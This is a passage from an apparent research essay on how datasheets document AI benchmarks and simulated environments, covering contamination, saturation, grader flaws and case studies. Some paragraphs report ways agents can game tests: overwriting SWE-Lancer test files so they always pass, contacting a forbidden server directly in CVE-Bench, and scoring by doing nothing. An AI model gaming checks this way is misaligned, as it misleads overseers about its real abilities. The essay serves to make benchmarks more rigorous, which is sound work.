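Memorising test questions raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. If two models have both memorised 10% of the questions, one with a true ability of 30% gains seven points and one with 90% gains only one, so their order stays the same. But if only one model has memorised that 10%, and its true ability is 60%, it will score 64% and beat a better model that gets 62% without having memorised any.

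Real estimates are similar in size. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) puts the contamination rate at 13.8% in a sample of 513 MMLU questions and the resulting score gains at 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category.

Recent evidence suggests that contamination is a bigger threat to claims such as "this model can solve 64% of these problems" than to claims that one model is better than another. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on the original wording of four benchmarks and on paraphrases, which a model is less likely to have memorised. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. By contrast, a model that researchers had deliberately trained on the GSM8K test fell ten places on the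 paraphrases. The public models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

Answers to several of the template's questions would make a reader suspect that a model was trained on the test. For example, if a datasheet says that the makers took the questions from a public website in 2019 and put the answers online, a model from 2026 was probably trained on them. The template has no question about whether the makers searched common training data for the test questions, or added a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test and remove it from their training data. No answer written at release can settle whether a later model is contaminated, since that depends on the model as much as on the benchmark.

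Contamination can also hide the effect of a bad answer key. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the problem doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI probed three models, each from a different company, and all three could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

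### Hidden questions and saturation

Some makers protect a test by keeping its questions or answers private. A datasheet may mention this in its answers about splits and distribution, but readers also need to know who runs the hidden test and how many attempts each developer gets. A developer who is allowed to submit a hundred versions of a model and keep the best one can fit the model to the hidden questions without seeing them.

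Secrecy also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark stays useful. A benchmark is *saturated* when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks using scores from public leaderboards. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best and n is the number of questions, their default calculation is:

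SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

SE estimates how much the gap between the two scores might vary by chance. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Ordinary statistics would divide by n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. For a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 90%, their formula gives an index of about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Dividing by n instead gives an index of practically zero. When they tried this on all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least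 saturated changed little. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, and a complete datasheet contains both. However, the effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, and the increase in saturation with age was not statistically significant on its own. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to show that keeping a benchmark private makes no difference.

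Low scores can also conceal saturation. On the physics benchmark CritPt, the published score for GPT-5.6-Sol was 32.3%. After Ansari and colleagues repaired questions, wrote their own answer key and used a different grader, the model scored 87.5% on the 54 of 70 problems they kept. A reader therefore needs to know about the key and the grader before deciding whether a benchmark is still useful. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that makers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. The template's maintenance questions cover updates and old versions, but a maker can answer all of them without deciding this in advance.

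### Suites of benchmarks

A suite repeats all these gaps across its components, and its makers must first decide whether to write one datasheet or many. In a single datasheet, "12,000 instances" might cover 11,000 school exam questions and 1,000 medical records, even though the two raise very different issues of consent. Separate datasheets avoid this but leave the combination undescribed. The most practical solution is probably to write one for each component and a short one for the suite that explains how the makers chose the components and what happens when users combine them.

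Licences show why the short one is necessary. Suppose a suite contains three datasets:

- Anyone may use dataset A for any purpose if they credit its makers.
- Dataset B has the same terms, but anyone who publishes an adapted version must release it under B's licence.
- Dataset C and any adaptations of it are for non-commercial use only.

If the suite's makers rewrite questions from B and C and merge them into one new dataset, no licence will satisfy both sets of terms, because B's require them to allow commercial use and C's forbid it. They can avoid the conflict by keeping the three datasets in separate files under their original licences. But a company that wants the suite's overall score for commercial purposes still needs permission to use C. A single datasheet with the entry "free to use with credit" would be wrong about two of the three datasets. Three separate datasheets could all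 be correct, but the company would still have to read all of them to find out that it can't calculate the average.

Versions are a similar problem. Among the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% reuse data from earlier benchmarks, and mistakes are copied with the data. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the answer key. According to a consensus of strong models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong label. Some of the errors came from older datasets such as GSM8K and reappeared in later benchmarks in many variants.

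The template's question about outside resources works if a suite links to its components. But if the makers copied the components into their own files, they can truthfully answer that the suite is self-contained and never say which version they copied. A correction to the original would then not reach the suite, and users would have no way of knowing that the suite needed it.

Finally, readers need to know how the makers average the scores. Imagine a suite with one component of 1,000 questions and two of 100 each:

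| | Component 1 (1,000 questions) | Component 2 (100) | Component 3 (100) | Average of the three scores | Share of all questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 50% | 50% | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| Model Y | 80% | 70% | 70% | 73.3% | 78.3% |

Model Y wins if each component counts equally, and Model X wins if each question does. Both methods are defensible, but the template has no question about which was used. An average can also hide a tradeoff. Desai and colleagues found that models that do well at refusing harmful requests tend to refuse too many harmless ones. A suite that averaged tests of both could give the same score to an overcautious model and one that complies with too many harmful requests.

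Even a benchmark's name may not identify which questions went into the average score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, trace a score of 0.994 on "MATH" to the advanced questions in MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis.

### Can makers add the missing questions?

Defenders of the template can reasonably reply that a benchmark maker is free to add questions about the scoring rule, the error rate of the answer key and the evidence for validity, and could answer them all before release. Gebru and colleagues wrote in the January 2020 draft that their questions were "not intended to be complete or prescriptive", and acknowledged that the most important facts about a dataset might be specific to its field.

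The reply shows that the template allows a good benchmark datasheet, but makers may still not write one. Conference papers can also include evidence of validity, yet nearly half of those reviewed by Bean and colleagues did not. If makers add their own questions, those questions will differ, which makes it harder to compare benchmarks.

Extra questions at release can't cover facts that don't exist yet, such as the harness a laboratory will use next year, what a future model will have memorised, or when the best scores will converge. Some of these facts belong in the report of each result, and newer evaluation forms include questions about them there. For the others, someone has to keep the datasheet up to date between versions of the dataset, because a benchmark can become contaminated and saturated without any change to its data.

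## Which questions still apply to a simulated environment?

A simulated environment has no stored instances to describe, but about half of the template's fifty questions still apply almost word for word. The others need rewording or don't apply. The template also lacks questions about some facts that can change a score by tens of percentage points.

### The parts of an environment

One example is a delivery game on a 20-by-20 grid. A courier starts at a depot and has to carry a parcel around walls to a customer's door. The AI system being tested, called the *agent*, controls the courier. On each step it can move her one square north, south, east or west, pick up the parcel, or put it down. She sees only the 25 squares around her. One complete run of the game is an *episode*. A *seed* is a number that fixes the game's random choices, such as where the walls and the door go. The makers publish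 10,000 seeds, 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing.

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, separate the world an agent acts in from the goal it has there:

environment = (S, A, P)

task = (R, ρ₀, γ, H)

- S is the set of states. In the delivery game, a state is a complete arrangement of walls, courier, parcel and door.
- A is the set of actions, of which the courier has six.
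- P is the transition rule. It gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the courier walks into a wall, she stays where she is with probability 1.
- R is the reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does. Here it is 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else.
- ρ₀ is the starting-state distribution, the probability that an episode begins with a particular layout.
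- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much a later reward counts in training. A test that only counts deliveries can ignore it.
- H is the horizon, which in this game is the maximum number of steps in an episode.

A full description also needs an observation rule, because agents often see only part of the state. The courier, for example, sees only 25 squares. Showing it the whole map would make the game much easier without changing anything in the list above.

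Tests of language models that act on a computer fit this definition loosely. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues, 2026) defines the environment as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) with its files and tools, and the task as a prompt plus a function that scores the output. Before the test, a separate program added indexes, scripts or notes to the sandbox without knowing the tasks. With the best preparation method, the same agent's average score rose from 0.353 to 0.529 on a data analysis benchmark, and from 0.197 to 0.471 on one that requires searching about 100,000 documents. One method lowered the score on a set of legal tasks from 0.260 to 0.227. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the agent found in its sandbox.

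### Why there are no raw data or labels

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library of environments that most training software supports. An agent needs only two commands to interact with an environment. "Reset" starts an episode and returns the first observation. "Step" carries out an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the episode is over.

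Everything the agent sees thus depends partly on the agent. Let π(a | o) be the probability that it chooses action a after observation o. If it considers only its latest observation, the probability of a particular episode τ with T steps is:

p(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | o₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × π(a_T₋₁ | o_T₋₁) P(s_T | s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)

The makers control ρ₀ and P, but the agent being tested supplies π. Suppose two agents receive the same seed, and one goes left around the first wall while the other goes right. From then on they see different squares. Neither series of observations existed before the test, and both agents may deliver the parcel, so the makers could not have stored one route as the correct label. They also could not have stored every route, because with six actions and 50 steps there are 6⁵⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 8 × 10³⁸.

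Episodes recorded in a simulated environment form an ordinary dataset with a size, a source and a licence. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) offers 338 such datasets, with about 350,000 episodes in total. Users still need to know about the environment that produced the recordings. Younis and colleagues warn that a changed time limit or a different simulator version is enough to make scores incomparable, and that the recorded steps alone don't reveal the mismatch. Minari therefore stores the environment's settings and seeds with each dataset, and lets the dataset's creators specify the software versions.

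An environment's interface doesn't show whether it runs on stored data. In *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) gave several benchmarks for web-browsing agents the same interface. One, WebLINX, consists of 31,586 single-step tasks from a static dataset, so the original datasheet template suits it well. Another, AssistantBench, sends agents to the live web, where nobody can list the observations in advance.

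### Questions that carry over

The fifty questions divide roughly as follows, although a few could go in a neighbouring column:

| Group | Carry over | Need translating | Lapse without people's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Composition | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Collection process | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Distribution | 6 | 0 | 0 |
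| Maintenance | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 16 | 9 |

Most of the questions that still apply are about the people and institutions responsible for a dataset, such as its funders, and these questions matter just as much for a simulated environment.

Licensing may be more complicated for an environment than for a dataset, because an environment often includes other people's software. Gymnasium used to require users of its Atari environments to install the game files separately, through an option called "accept-rom-license". According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, a later version of the Atari package includes the files. The template's question about third-party restrictions covers this case as written.

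The question about unsuitable uses is also valuable without changes. The Farama Foundation, which maintains a popular set of simulated robots, writes in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* that the models date from around 2012 and are "not realistic relative to actual robot systems". A company choosing software for a real walking robot would learn from this not to rely on scores from these environments.

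For some environments, the most important question may be the one about external resources. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. Of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, 13 no longer worked because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. An answer noting that the websites might change would have warned readers that a low score could be due more to those changes than to the agent's ability.

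Maintenance is harder for an environment than for a folder of text, because an environment can stop working when the software it depends on changes. The second and third versions of Gymnasium's simulated robots depended on a package that nobody maintained any more, so in June 2025 the Farama Foundation moved them to a separate project. Younis and colleagues report that the recordings in D4RL, a widely used benchmark, came from outdated software and that the settings were not stored with the data. They produced new recordings with current software but could not reproduce the old ones exactly.

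### Questions that need translating

The sixteen questions in the middle column assume that the makers have stored instances. Their purpose still makes sense if the makers answer them about the program that creates the instances:

| Topic in the template | Question for an environment | Possible answer for the delivery game |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and number of instances | What is a starting state, and how many are there? | A layout of walls, depot and door; 10,000 seeds |
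| Sample and sampling strategy | What does the generator vary, and how likely is each result? | Between 10% and 30% of squares are walls, with every share equally likely |
| Contents of an instance, and missing information | What does the agent observe, and what remains hidden? | The 25 nearest squares; the rest of the map is hidden |
| Label | What earns a reward, and what does the grader count as success? | A parcel at the door before the step limit |
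| Relationships between instances | Must any tasks run in a fixed order? | No |
| Splits | Which seeds or levels are for training and which for testing, and why? | Seeds 1 to 8,000 for training and the rest for testing, to measure performance on new layouts |
| Errors and redundancies | Are any starting states impossible or repeated? | A route-finding program solved all 10,000 layouts and found no duplicates |
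| Collection methods and dates | How did the makers design and check the environment, and what period does it represent? | Two students wrote the generator in 2026; it represents no real town |
| Processing, raw data and software | Which wrappers surround the environment, and can users remove them? | None |

The question about samples applies to both the test seeds and the generator. The 2,000 test seeds are a sample of what the generator can produce, so ordinary statistics can show how precise a score is. If an agent succeeds on 60% of them, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. That calculation can't show whether the generator resembles real streets. If the generator never produces a one-way street, ten million seeds would be no better than 2,000 as evidence of how the agent handles one. Makers should therefore describe what the generator leaves out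 as well as how many seeds they used.

Even the number of tasks is hard to compare between environments. In BrowserGym, WebArena has 812 tasks with no random variation. The first level of WorkArena, a set of office tasks, has only 33 templates, but some of these have thousands of configurations. A datasheet that gave only the numbers 812 and 33 would make WorkArena look much smaller than it is.

Seeds are also a weaker substitute for stored data than they appear, because the same seed produces the same layout only if the generator and the software it relies on stay the same. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, ran several releases of one simulated pendulum from the same starting states with the same actions. The releases differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step, a rounding difference.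 But the pendulum is chaotic, so the gap grew about tenfold every 32 steps until the observations no longer resembled each other. The makers of the delivery game could avoid some of this trouble by saving the 2,000 test layouts as files, so that users could at least begin from the same states even if their software had changed.

Splitting training and test levels by seed has a similar weakness. Seeds 17 and 9,004 could produce the same layout, and an agent might then remember the route from training. Comparing the layouts would reveal this. Even new layouts test only whether an agent can handle more maps of a familiar kind. A claim that the agent can deliver in larger towns would require test levels with larger maps than the training levels.

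A dataset's makers can read every label before release, but an environment's makers can't check every grading decision in advance, because the behaviour to be graded hasn't happened yet. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show how to build a task with an example that asks for the year of Einstein's birth. Its grader accepts any message containing "1879", so "It was not 1879" would also pass. The example is deliberately simple, but it shows why a datasheet should give the grader's actual rule, because a description such as "checks that the answer is correct" would hide the flaw.

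A *wrapper* is a layer of code that changes what goes into or comes out of an environment without altering the environment itself. Like the preprocessing of data, it can change what a test measures. One wrapper might show the courier the whole map, and another might repeat each of her moves. Both versions of the environment would have the same name and seeds. In April 2026, the Farama Foundation corrected a wrapper that rescales rewards, because it worked differently for several parallel copies of an environment than for a single copy. Two researchers who truthfully reported using the same wrapper could therefore have trained their agents on different rewards.

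### Questions that lapse

Nine questions apply only if the data relate to people. They cover subpopulations, the identification of individuals, sensitive information, the source of the data, notification, consent and its withdrawal, effects on those people, and how long the makers may keep the data. The makers of the delivery game can leave these questions out.

A simulated environment can still contain personal data. If the delivery addresses came from a courier company's records, all nine questions would apply. A copy of a social media site may contain posts by real people. Recorded episodes can also come from human players, as in some Minari datasets, and those players could reasonably ask who will use the recordings.

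### Facts for which there is no question

Some of the information a reader needs has no counterpart in stored data, so translating the template does not produce a question about it:

| Missing fact | Possible statement for the delivery game |
|---|---|
| Dynamics and known bugs | Walking into a wall uses up a step; in version 1, couriers could slip between diagonal walls |
| Reset between runs | The program deletes the old map and parcel before each episode |
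| Action interface | Six actions; each move covers one square |
| Time and compute limits | 100 steps per episode and ten seconds per decision |
| Network access | None |
| Randomness | None after the seed has fixed the layout |
| Grader errors | The makers watched 200 episodes and found one wrong verdict |
| Effect of version changes | The same agent scores 71% on version 1 and 78% on version 2 |

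The template includes questions about errors and errata, so a careful maker could mention the diagonal walls there. But it has no question about the rules of movement, and a reader who doesn't know those rules can't tell whether a behavior is a bug or intended.

### Limits and actions

The step limit alone can decide a result. Suppose an agent can complete every layout, but 40% of the layouts need 60 steps and the others need no more than 50. Its score is the share of layouts that it completes within the limit:

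score(H) = layouts completed in H steps or fewer / all test layouts

Under a 50-step limit, the agent delivers 1,200 of the 2,000 parcels and scores 60%. With the same seeds and grader but a 100-step limit, the same agent delivers all of them and scores 100%. A rival that scores 80% under a 100-step limit is worse than this agent, but would look better if its score were compared with the agent's 50-step score.

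BrowserGym (Le Sellier De Chezelles et al.) suggests limits of 10 steps for the simple web tasks in MiniWoB, 30 for WebArena, and 50 for the harder levels of WorkArena. These limits are optional, so a reader can't assume that a published score used them.

A step limit is almost meaningless without a description of the available actions, because they determine how much an agent can do in one step. BrowserGym agents can choose from a list of simple actions, such as clicking a numbered button, or write Python code that controls the browser. A few lines of code can do the work of several clicks. If the courier had an action called "walk to the door", a 60-step delivery might take only four or five steps, and the 50-step limit would no longer matter.

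A datasheet should also record what happens when time runs out. Gymnasium distinguishes between episodes that reach a natural end and those cut off by the time limit. Younis and colleagues explain that confusing the two distorts training. If time runs out at step 50 when a courier is two squares from the door, a training program that treats the cut-off as a natural end may assign no value to being near the door. This distinction led to a new version of CarRacing, a Gymnasium driving game. Completing the track counted as a cut-off in version 2 and counts as a natural end in version 3.

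### Resets and access

If the program doesn't fully reset the delivery game, a parcel from the last episode might still be at the door, and the grader could credit the next agent with a delivery it didn't make. The same thing can happen in web benchmarks, where agents edit profiles, write posts and place orders. WebArena and VisualWebArena run on copies of websites inside Docker containers, software packages that users can restore to their original state. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues restore them before testing each agent, so that changes such as an edited user profile don't affect the next agent.

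Tasks within a single run can also interfere with each other. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues therefore specify an order for some of them, which limits them to running two to four WebArena tasks at once. Researchers who want faster results have a reason to ignore the order, and more of them probably would if a datasheet gave the order without explaining it.

A test's results also depend on what the agent can reach. Zhu and colleagues studied CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. In one type of attack, the agent has to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. The grader only checked whether anyone had contacted the server, and the agents were on the same network, so they could contact it themselves without tricking the website. Success rates fell by 10% after Zhu and colleagues fixed this flaw. A question about network access might have led the benchmark's makers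 to notice it earlier.

Access to files can be even more damaging. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming work, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but agents could overwrite the files without the password. An agent could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100% without completing any jobs.

### Bugs, randomness and versions

Gymnasium puts a version number in the name of every environment, as in "CarRacing-v2", and its maintainers raise the number when they make a change that could affect results. The reasons they have given show how many sorts of change there are:

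| Environment | Change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher, version 5 | The block that a robot arm pushes had been lighter than air | The task itself changes |
| LunarLander, version 3 | A reset had not always removed the whole of the old world | The same seed could give different results |
| Taxi, version 4 | The option for rainy weather had not worked as documented | Agents trained on the old option practised a different task |
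| Several simulated robots, version 5 | Robots had received a reward for being "healthy" even when they were not | Agents now learn faster |

Before version 5, one robot also had a friction value of 0.9 on its right foot and 1.9 on its left. Researchers used these environments in hundreds of papers, so long, heavy use evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will find every bug and fix it quickly.

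Two versions of the same environment can also differ in randomness. SLM Lab's *Changelog*, which documents a software library for training agents, warns that version 5 of the Atari games repeats an agent's previous action with probability 0.25. Version 4, which most benchmarks use, does not. A researcher who wrote only that an agent had played Pong would leave out whether the game repeated actions this way, which makes it considerably harder.

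Towers and colleagues caution that an environment's version should never fully replace the version of the whole project, because wrappers and other software can also affect results. For example, a new release of Gymnasium corrected the reward wrapper, but the environments inside that wrapper kept their version numbers.

Reference values can change as well. Benchmarks such as D4RL convert the total reward R to a scale on which a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100:

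score = 100 × (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

Younis and colleagues used stronger experts for some of their new datasets. On Walker2D, a two-legged robot, their expert earns 1.49 times as much reward as the one in D4RL. If a random agent earns about zero, behaviour that used to score 100 now scores about 67. A reader who didn't know about the new expert could easily mistake the lower score for a decline in the agent's ability.

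However, hidden changes to the physics seem to be rare in well-maintained projects. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of releases across eleven environments and found no evidence that the dynamics had changed. They did find that observations in Reacher, a simulated arm, combine joint angles from the end of a step with a fingertip position from slightly earlier. The discrepancy is about six billionths, far too small to affect results. Their audit is a good reason to trust Gymnasium's version numbers, but those of less well-maintained environments may be less reliable.

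Makers who know of no bugs may not have looked in the right place. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately corrupted the observations, actions and rewards that passed between four simulated tasks and a training program. When they altered up to 10% of the values, a check of whether the agent had learned enough caught at most one faulty run in ten. A step-by-step comparison of records from both sides caught the fault in all 585 runs where they tried it. They also describe a real fault in Gymnasium 1.3. In one of its reset modes, the statistics left out the first reward of every episode after the first, and training continued without any warning.

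*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) documents five further recurring defects in simulations of electric-car charging. Asking "Are there any known bugs?" is therefore not enough. Makers should also say which checks they ran, since an agent learning to play in an environment is weak evidence that the environment works.

### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist found

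Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for benchmarks in which agents carry out tasks of several steps. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building such tests. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers three topics:

- Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict matches what the agent really achieved.
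- Reporting covers what the makers publish, including the benchmark's known weaknesses and their effect on scores.

The ten checks for task validity would fill several gaps in the template. Makers should specify the versions of tools, make sure that online services are available and won't limit the agent's requests, and stop the test if a service fails. They should clear everything left over from the previous task, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment at release. They should also verify the answers and the set-up, and write a program that solves the tasks to prove they can be solved. Finally, they should investigate surprising results in trial runs, because an agent that fails easy tasks may have met an impossible one, and one that succeeds only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

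When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. The grading faults were often simple:

| Benchmark | Fault in the grading | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success when a customer's request is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
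| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | Tests of a program vary the numbers it receives, but not their arrangement | Scores about 31 percentage points too high |
| CVE-Bench | A command in the database log counts as a successful attack, even if it never ran | Scores 32.5% too high |

On the same τ-bench tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o scored only 35%, less than an agent that did nothing. The delivery game could easily give credit for doing nothing too. Suppose that in 200 of the 2,000 test layouts, walls surround the door and the right response is to leave the parcel at the depot. A courier who never moves would score 10%. The makers could prevent this by requiring the courier to report that the delivery is impossible, or they could publish a motionless courier's score next to the others.

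These figures are better evidence that serious faults occur than of how common or large they usually are. Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks partly for their popularity, so seven out of ten may not be typical. The effects also aren't comparable. The 38% is the score an agent could get on τ-bench by doing nothing, not the amount by which the benchmark overstated the scores of serious agents. The 31 points come from re-examining programs that one research team had published.

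The checklist also has gaps. None of its ten checks on tasks covers the step limit or the list of available actions, so a benchmark could pass them all and readers still couldn't interpret the 60% in the delivery game.

### Could the code replace the answers?

An environment is a program, so one could argue that readers can already answer most of these questions from its code. The code contains the exact step limit, the transition rule and the grader, and it can't go out of date as a description can. Software can also record some facts more reliably than people do. BrowserGym's companion tool, AgentLab, saves the benchmark version, package versions, operating system and time of each experiment, so makers have little reason to type such details by hand.

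But the code shows only what an environment does, not what its makers wanted it to do. The rain in Taxi was a bug because the documentation described different weather. Without that description, a reader of the code would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. Users also can't inspect the code of everything an agent encounters. WorkArena runs on a company's demonstration servers, and AssistantBench relies on live websites.

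Gebru and colleagues object to automatic datasheets. Their objection is a good reason for people to write about an environment's purpose, its intended rules, its unsuitable uses and the checks they ran, but a much weaker reason to copy out version numbers and step limits by hand, since software can attach these to every score.

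## How have makers of simulated benchmarks filled in the template?

The template describes a dataset by its instances, so makers of a simulated environment must first decide what to treat as an instance. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, treated whole environments as instances. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026), in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, used recordings of a simulated robot, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, used household tasks with their solutions. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, documented videos of people playing Minecraft and human judgments of AI players. These four teams wrote datasheets, but Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, stated that their benchmark was not a dataset and documented it in their own way.

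These cases are not a representative sample. Luo and colleagues identified more than 200 milestone papers on environments, and makers who publish a long appendix of documentation are probably more careful than most. The cases can show how the template works when fairly careful makers use it, but not how often makers use it well.

| Datasheet | Instance | Number | Label or target | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
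| Laidlaw and colleagues | A decision problem | 155 | How much practice an algorithm needs | None |
| Cherepanov and colleagues | A recorded episode | 22,500 | The reward at every step | Three groups by task length, but no training and test sets |
| Li and colleagues | A household task with a plan | 438 | A correct sequence of actions | All for testing |
| Milani and colleagues | A video, or a comparison of two players | 13,928 and 3,049 | Players' actions and judges' verdicts | None |

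Each of the four datasheets omits at least one fact that readers need to interpret a score, although that fact appears elsewhere in the same paper. The missing fact is usually about the environment rather than the stored material.

### Whole environments

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Theorists have formulas for how much practice it should need, but calculating them requires a complete table of the environment that lists the next state and the reward for every action in every state. Laidlaw and colleagues built such tables for 155 decision problems and called the collection BRIDGE. They took 67 problems from Atari games, 55 from the computer-generated levels of Procgen, and 33 from the small grid worlds of MiniGrid.

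A complete table turns an environment into stored data. In the shortest version of the Atari game Atlantis, the agent chooses among four actions at each of ten steps, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. These lead to only 49 different states. A program can visit every state and save the results, and the template's questions about size, errors and raw data can then be answered as they would be for any other dataset. Laidlaw and colleagues report that they tested the tables against the original games, and they provide runnable versions so users can do the same.

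This works only for small, deterministic environments with a fixed list of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues left out problems with more than 100 million states and shortened many episodes to stay below that limit. They disclose the shortening in their datasheet, where they also warn that findings may not carry over to environments with randomness, continuous actions or long episodes.

The datasheet is much less informative about how they changed the games. Its answer on preprocessing is that "various preprocessing and analysis was done", with a reference to the account of how they built the tables. A different part of the appendix describes the changes. In most of the Atari games, each action lasts 30 frames, so the agent can act only twice a second, and the ten-step version of Alien covers about five seconds of play. The episode ends as soon as the player loses a life, and many games have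 rescaled rewards. Someone who read only the datasheet would know that the episodes were short, but not that a fast reaction was impossible.

The total of 155 includes many Atari games more than once, with different time limits, according to the datasheet. Breakout alone accounts for eight of the 67 Atari problems, so a researcher who averaged results over the whole collection would give it eight times the weight of a game that appears once.

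The question about labels received the most inventive answer. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the target for each problem could be its sample complexity, the number of steps after which an algorithm has at least an even chance of having found the best possible behaviour:

N = min { n : P(J(πₙ) = J*) ≥ 1/2 }

Here πₙ is the behaviour the algorithm has learned after n steps, J is its expected total reward, and J* is the highest total possible. To estimate N, Laidlaw and colleagues took the median of five runs and kept the best result from several settings. Unlike the sentiment of a film review, this target depends on the algorithm and on how well someone has tuned it. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, failed to find the best behaviour within five million steps on 60 of the 155 problems. For those, users know only that N is probably above five million, which seems inconsistent with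 the datasheet's answer that no information is missing.

Laidlaw and colleagues left out the creators, funders and contact address to stay anonymous to reviewers, and these answers were still missing from a version with all three names on its title page. Their copyright answer is frank, and would tell a company's lawyer more than a confident "No". They write that the games' original creators hold the copyright, that no holder has complained as far as they know, and that they are unsure whether releasing the tables infringes it.

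Instances can also come from a generator. The datasheet of *ProcTHOR* (2022), a system that generates virtual houses for training simulated robots, lists 10,000 houses and says users can make many more with the code. The makers also planned to release a static set of one million house files. The instance count therefore reflects how many houses they saved, not how many the generator can produce. A house file alone doesn't define a test, because the same house can be used for many tasks.

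### Recordings

MIKASA-Robo-VLA has 90 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In most of them, the robot sees a cue, such as the colour of a cube, and has to act on it after the cue has disappeared. Cherepanov and colleagues released 250 recordings of successful attempts at each task, and their datasheet describes these recordings.

The datasheet by Cherepanov and colleagues answers fewer than 20 of the template's fifty questions and names no funder or maintainer, but several answers are unusually frank. They did not record when they collected the data. For 34 tasks, the recordings came from trained programs that they have not released, so nobody can replay those attempts from the published data alone. They saved a seed for every episode, but they explain that recreating its starting state also requires the same simulator software, objects and settings. A researcher who wants to reproduce the recordings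 can learn from these answers what else to request.

The most practical warning is that the two versions of the recordings, RLDS and LeRobot, list episodes in different orders. Many users will prefer the LeRobot version because it takes up 25.9 GiB, compared with 287.4 GiB for RLDS, but its records contain no rewards or seeds. Those are in a separate file in the LeRobot folder, which follows the RLDS order. If a user matched that file to the LeRobot records by episode number, episode 7 could receive the rewards of a different attempt, and no error message would appear. Matching by length would not solve the problem either, because every task has at least two episodes of the same length. Only the success markers would still be correct, since every released episode succeeded.

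Cherepanov and colleagues are also specific about unsuitable uses. They advise against using the data to argue that a robot is ready for the real world, since the recordings contain no failures and nobody tested a physical robot. They add that a score is not by itself evidence of memory. Their own baseline, a robot-control model without a memory of earlier images, shows why. On seven tasks, the robot has to choose from three, five or six candidates, and the model made 20 attempts at each task. A robot that moved competently but forgot the cue and guessed would expect this many successes:

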